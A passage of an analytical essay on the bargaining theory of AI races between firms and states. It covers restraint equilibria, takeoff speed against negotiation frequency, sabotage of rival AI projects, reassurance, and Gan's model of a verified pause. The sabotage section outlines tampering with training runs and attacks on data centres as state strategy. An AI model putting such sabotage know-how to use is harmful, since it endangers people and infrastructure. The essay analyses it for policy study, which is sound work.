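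*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) lets both sides adjust their speed continuously. The players are firms, though Fudenberg and Koh think the results might also apply to the United States and China. Safety research advances at a speed *g*, measured as a fraction of the maximum speed of AI development. Whenever the most advanced AI is ahead of safety research, a disaster could end both firms' profits. Until a disaster happens, a firm's profits rise with its own capability at a rate α and fall with its rival's at a smaller rate β.

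Whether constant racing or permanent restraint from a tie is stable depends on how much risk racing creates. Only racing is stable if the risk is below (1 − *g*)(α − β), only restraint is stable if it is above (1 − *g*)α, and both are stable in between. For rival states, β might be almost as large as α because one side's gain nearly equals the other's loss. The lower threshold would then be close to zero, so intense rivalry would not rule out restraint.

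With restraint, the leader slows down to the speed of safety research if the risk is high enough and the leader isn't too far ahead of safety. The follower keeps racing until it catches up, then slows down too. The leader therefore gives up its whole lead without any transfer.

One of the paper's examples shows when this is worthwhile. The leader starts level with safety and slightly ahead of its rival, and the risk is in the middle range. Per unit of its initial profits, the leader gets 0.345 if both race, 0.370 if it slows down and the rival later does too, and 0.340 if it slows down until the rival catches up and both then race.

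If the leader hands over enough technology to bring the rival level at once, its payoff falls from 0.370 to 0.362 (2%) if both sides then show restraint, and from 0.345 to 0.312 (10%) if they race. The transfer adds no immediate risk of disaster, because the risk depends only on the most advanced AI. In this example, the leader loses little from a concession when it would have let its rival catch up anyway, and about four times as much when it expects a race.

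Whether each side can count on the other's restraint depends on what it can see of the other's work. Fudenberg and Koh also consider firms that keep new models internal for a fixed period before releasing them. If *g* is 0.5 and the period is six months, a firm that secretly races can build a lead worth three months of full-speed development before its rival notices. At intermediate levels of risk, restraint is stable only if this hidden period is short enough. A concession is therefore worse for the giver if the recipient can hide what it builds with it.

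## Whether negotiation can keep pace with AI progress

Two states can bargain over a gradual shift in power only if they can negotiate while it is still under way. If AI research accelerates over two years, talks every six months can probably keep up. If the acceleration takes three months, it can begin and end between two meetings, so the states would have to settle the terms before it starts.

### How much can change between two rounds of talks

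Fearon's result that a continuous p(x) allows peace assumes that nothing else changes within a period, the time a state needs to answer a demand and exploit its last gain. AI would keep improving during that time. *Superintelligence Strategy* points out that even a tenfold speedup would fit a decade of AI development into a year. At that speed, AI would advance as much in the six months between two meetings as it previously did in five years.

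Suppose that a concession takes the recipient from parity to 54% of the two states' combined AI. If AI alone decides wars and p(x) = x, its chance of winning is 0.54. A takeoff then makes both states' AI grow ten times as fast, after which growth continues at the new rate. By the growth law, a small lead grows in proportion to the growth rate, so the recipient's chance ends up at about 0.83 however long the takeoff lasts. If nobody adjusts the terms, the recipient's approximate chance of winning at each meeting is:

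| Months since the concession | 24-month takeoff | 3-month takeoff |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| 6 | 0.55 | 0.83 |
| 12 | 0.57 | 0.83 |
| 18 | 0.62 | 0.83 |
| 24 | 0.83 | 0.83 |

In the short takeoff, the recipient's chance rises by 0.29 between the first and second meetings. This exceeds 0.25, Powell's threshold for very patient states when war destroys 20% of the stakes. The chance changes smoothly from day to day, but a giver that can act only at the meetings faces the whole increase at once.

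In the long takeoff, the largest rise between meetings is 0.21, so the states can still reach a deal. If they met only once a year, the last rise would be 0.26, which is too large for a deal even in this takeoff. To stay below the threshold, they have to meet at least about every ten months in the long takeoff and every five or six weeks in the short one.

As in the earlier example with φ = 1.5, most of the change comes late. Even in the long takeoff, the odds change by 8 percentage points in the first 18 months and by 21 in the last six.

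Leaders can bring a meeting forward, but an emergency meeting helps only if the giver has noticed the change, knows what to ask for and can check whether it gets it. A long conversion time would help. If the recipient's AI leaps ahead in three months but its new drones take another year to build, the two sides can meet at least once more before the military balance changes, whereas a cyberattack might not leave them time to meet.

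### Sabotage as an alternative to talks

A state that can't negotiate in time might try to slow its rival down. *Superintelligence Strategy* argues that the threat of sabotage already restrains the major powers, because any state that tries to dominate the others through AI must expect them to disable its project first. The paper calls this situation "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", after nuclear mutual assured destruction.

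The paper describes an escalation ladder that begins with spying. The next step is covert sabotage, in which hackers or insiders tamper with training so that the finished model performs poorly. Open cyberattacks on a data centre's cooling or power supply follow, then missile strikes on the data centre itself, and finally wider hostilities.

The argument depends on sabotage being easier than defence. Training runs are unpredictable even without interference, so a developer may not realise that someone has sabotaged one. Data centres above ground can't currently withstand hypersonic missiles. Building one deep underground could take three to five times as long, which would be too slow in a fast takeoff. It could also bring the project's cost to several hundred billion dollars, and the data centre could still be vulnerable to hackers and disloyal staff.

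By Powell's threshold, the bar for sabotage could be very low, but it rises if sabotage might lead to war. Suppose that sabotage alone would destroy 2% of the stakes and a war 80%:

| Chance that sabotage leads to war | Expected loss (d) | Shift that makes sabotage worthwhile | Enough in the 24-month takeoff? | Enough in the 3-month takeoff? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.02 | 0.02 | Yes | Yes |
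| 10% | 0.10 | 0.11 | Yes | Yes |
| 25% | 0.22 | 0.27 | No | Yes |
| 40% | 0.33 | 0.50 | No | No |

These thresholds are probably too low, because Powell's condition assumes that fighting settles the dispute for good. Sabotage only delays a rival, and the state may have to repeat it.

*Superintelligence Strategy* argues that easy sabotage is stabilising because it discourages attempts at dominance. But bargaining theory suggests that when attacking is easy, a smaller shift in power is enough to make agreement impossible. Easy sabotage therefore keeps the peace only if the rising state knows roughly where that threshold is and slows down to stay below it. That is hard to do if neither side can tell how much a new model shifts the balance of power. The paper's proposals address part of this problem. States would make clear which actions they would respond to and how, and would use inspections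 to distinguish a dangerous project from ordinary commercial AI.

Critics doubt that sabotage would work, including Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*. Rendall and colleagues, who cite this and other commentaries, think it is unclear whether cyberattacks could eliminate a rival's AI programme. Missile strikes would mean attacking a nuclear power. *Superintelligence Strategy* had already said that missile strikes are probably unnecessary, but the strategy then depends more on cyberattacks. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) note that estimates of preventive conflict vary widely, with *Superintelligence Strategy* at the high extreme and work by Zachary Burdette and colleagues at the low one.

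A party making a concession might see the option of sabotage as insurance. This would work better for chips than for model weights or knowledge. A strike on a data centre destroys the recipient's computing power, but copies of a model and what the recipient's engineers have learned can survive elsewhere. Once the recipient replaces the chips, it can continue from where it was.

### What leaders believe about the shift

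States act on the shifts in power they expect, and many leaders may not expect one from AI. Rendall and colleagues think policymakers are likely to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction while they lack concrete evidence of it.

In the three-month takeoff, the odds shift by 0.29. If sabotage has a 10% chance of leading to war, it is worthwhile only when the expected shift is above 0.11, so leaders would have to be about 37% sure that the takeoff was coming. Leaders who gave it a 10% chance would not sabotage the rival. Their doubt might also lead them to make concessions they would later regret, such as selling the rival chips or tolerating its theft of model weights.

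It also may not last if a rival's AI is visibly improving itself. Rendall and colleagues compare the choice leaders might then face with the Cuban missile crisis, when the United States was prepared to risk nuclear war. If intelligence reports raised leaders' estimate from 10% to 80% in a week, the shift they expected would jump from 0.03 to 0.23, even if the rival's AI had improved quite smoothly. A crisis over Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, could make such a sudden change more dangerous.

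### Whether a rising state can reassure its rival

Patell and Guest consider how the United States could persuade its rivals that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. They name three things that rivals may be unsure of:

1. whether AI could give anyone a decisive strategic advantage;
2. whether the United States is on course to get one;
3. whether it would use the advantage to destroy them.

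If a rival gives each of these a probability of 50%, assuming the earlier ones are true, its overall estimate is 12.5%. Lowering only the last to 20% reduces the estimate to 5%. Reassurance therefore doesn't have to be complete, and Patell and Guest think a modest gain in confidence might be enough to prevent an attack. The same reasoning applies to a recipient that wants to reassure its giver.

States usually make a promise believable by accepting a penalty for breaking it. This works less well with AI, because a penalty that looks large today may be trivial to a state that AI has made far richer and more powerful. The state's leaders, or their intentions, may also have changed by then.

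Patell and Guest find that spending money just to show good faith proves very little, because an aggressive state would spend it too. Such a state gains even more than a peaceful one from avoiding an attack while it is still vulnerable. A public promise is somewhat better because breaking it damages the state's reputation. But voters may not punish a government for deceiving an enemy, and other countries may have no leverage left. A deposit that the state loses if it breaks its promise gives it a material reason to comply, though the deposit would have to be worth more to the state than domination.

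A state could most reliably reassure a rival by making the harmful action impossible. For example, it could build AI that refuses to help overthrow foreign governments, as Delaney suggested. But developers can't yet make AI refuse reliably, and the rival would have to verify that the state had no secret systems without the restriction. Even a restricted system might help invent technology that its owner could use for an attack, or help build an unrestricted successor. Hardware that enforces limits on AI could solve some of these problems, but Patell and Guest cite an estimate that the technology may take several years to develop.

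These measures are much more promising if leads fade. A rival that expects to catch up in three years needs to trust a promise only for that long. If φ stays above 1 and the rival expects to keep falling further behind, it needs an indefinite promise from a state with less and less reason to keep it.

### Bargaining over power itself

A rising state could also give up some of the power it is about to gain. In *Bargaining over power*, Chadefaux (2011) argues that most models of war overlook this possibility because they let states bargain only over territory or other benefits. In his model, two states bargain over a territory and, separately, over the resources that decide who would win a war. If the declining state fears the next period, the rising state can remove that fear by handing over enough resources now. Chadefaux proves that war then never occurs, however large or fast the shift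 in power would otherwise have been.

States sometimes bargain this way. Chadefaux's examples include the removal of Soviet missiles from Cuba, demilitarised zones and treaties that limit weapons. He also mentions that France ordered its troops back 10 km from the German border on 30 July 1914. This did not stop Germany from declaring war on France four days later.

With AI, the rising state would have to give up part of its lead in advance to offset growth that hasn't happened yet. In the example with the two takeoffs, suppose the recipient wants to reassure the giver by ensuring that its own chance of winning will still be 0.54 at the next meeting. In the 24-month takeoff, it has to give up 22% of its lead at the first meeting, then 29%, 41% and 69% at the next three. In the three-month takeoff, it has to give up 90% at once, based on a forecast. If φ is below 1, its lead shrinks without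 any such concession.

Chadefaux's theorem assumes that both states know how power will shift and can divide its sources finely. In Chadefaux's dissertation, *Negotiating Power* (2009), war becomes possible when capabilities are indivisible or intangible, or when giving them up would weaken a state against third parties. AI raises all three difficulties, because model weights are indivisible, knowledge is intangible, and if the United States reduced its lead over China, it would also reduce its lead over everyone else. Chips are therefore the most obvious thing to trade in such a bargain.

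Chadefaux also argues that Fearon's result, that small enough demands always keep the peace, holds only if both states care equally about the future. He finds in his dissertation that states fight to gain capabilities only when additional capabilities bring increasing returns in power. Feedback with φ above 1 could produce such returns.

### Agreements to limit the pace

The two states could instead agree to pause the acceleration. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause between a leader and a follower that is six months behind. The follower progresses through its own research and by copying the leader. Copying closes about 11% of the capability gap each month and accounts for 81% of the follower's progress at the start. If the leader stops, the follower has less to copy as the gap narrows, so it needs twelve months to catch up instead of six.

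Twelve months is also the time the leader has to discover and respond to a secret breach. But this window shrinks during the pause even if both states comply. In Gan's model, each state's computing power keeps doubling every six months, so a follower that starts cheating later catches up faster. The window falls to 8.6 months one year into the pause and 5.7 months after two years.

The agreement's survival depends on the cost of inspections. Gan assumes that cooperation is worth 2.5 to each state, a race is worth 1, and a successful secret advance is worth 3.2. A state then gains nothing by cheating if inspectors have at least a 32% chance of discovering it in time. As the window shrinks, inspections must become more intensive to maintain that chance. After 18.9 months, the window falls below 6.9 months, and inspections cost more than the 1.5 that each state gains by cooperating instead of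 racing.

| Change to Gan's main example | Last month in which the agreement can hold |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Inspections cost half as much | 31.8 |
| Inspections cost twice as much | Never |
| The leader needs two months to restart its research | 10.9 |
| Computing power doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| Both states do equal safety research, and inspectors verify it | 25.5 |
| An unrestricted takeoff would last 36 months instead of 18 | 19.1 |

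Most surprisingly, the last row shows that a slower takeoff barely extends the agreement, because the growth of computing power sets the pace during the pause. Without copying, Gan's formula for the window doesn't depend on the strength of the feedback. In the growth law, the lag in months likewise doesn't depend on φ, though φ still affects what a state could do with a lead of a few months.

A capability concession made before a pause can make the pause much harder to maintain. If the follower has as much computing power as the leader, relies entirely on its own research and is still six months behind, it catches up in 4.4 months. At Gan's assumed inspection cost, an agreement is then impossible from the start, but it becomes possible if inspections cost half as much. A state that hopes to negotiate a pause later therefore has an extra reason to be careful about conceding chips. If the two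 states are equal in both chips and capability, a pause can hold only if a cheater would need a long lead to gain a decisive advantage. The pause lasts until month 12.4 if the required lead is twelve months, but it can't begin if the required lead is six.

The dates follow from payoffs and costs that Gan chose for illustration. The model also treats being overtaken during the pause as a strategic defeat. In the main example, however, the leader reaches the most advanced level first even if the follower cheats from the start and the leader waits the full 36 months. The timing therefore matters only if a temporary lead is useful in itself, for example because a state can use it to launch a cyberattack before the lead disappears.

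For an agreement to hold, cheating must also provoke a response. If a race carries an 80% risk of catastrophe, as in Gan's simulation, the leader would at first rather tolerate cheating than resume racing, so its threat to do so is not credible. Safety research during the pause gradually makes a race less dangerous and the threat more credible. With these risks, an agreement can hold only from month 6.1 to month 10.4.

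*Superintelligence Strategy* is more pessimistic about pauses, since armed forces want the capabilities that a pause would forbid and nobody has an adequate way to verify compliance. Rendall and colleagues warn that as algorithms improve, developers may eventually be able to build superintelligence on widely available hardware, and counting chips would no longer reveal a secret project.

### What talks can achieve at different speeds

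Conceding now and renegotiating later is safest while φ is below 1, because the lead created by the concession fades. Promises of restraint that last only a few years also depend on that lead fading. If φ is above 1, regular talks can work only if the takeoff is slow enough to allow several meetings. If the takeoff lasts only a few months, arrangements such as an agreed pause, inspectors with access to data centres, or a schedule for sharing advances must already be in place when it begins. The recipient of the concession may resist these arrangements while it doubts that a takeoff is coming, and the giver may lose its leverage once the recipient stops doubting.

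The United States and China announced talks on AI in September 2026. Meeting regularly to adjust the terms of any agreement would be enough if takeoff is slow. If it is fast, the two countries would need to agree in advance on what evidence of acceleration would oblige either side to slow down, and how inspectors would confirm that it had done so.

Safety research may be the easiest place to start. Rendall and colleagues note that the United States told the Soviet Union about its devices for preventing unauthorised use of nuclear weapons, because neither country wanted the other to lose control of its arsenal. Countries could similarly share methods for keeping AI under control, as long as those methods don't also make the recipient's AI much more powerful. In Gan's model, equal safety research extends a pause by more than six months, since it makes cooperation more valuable without helping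 the follower catch up.
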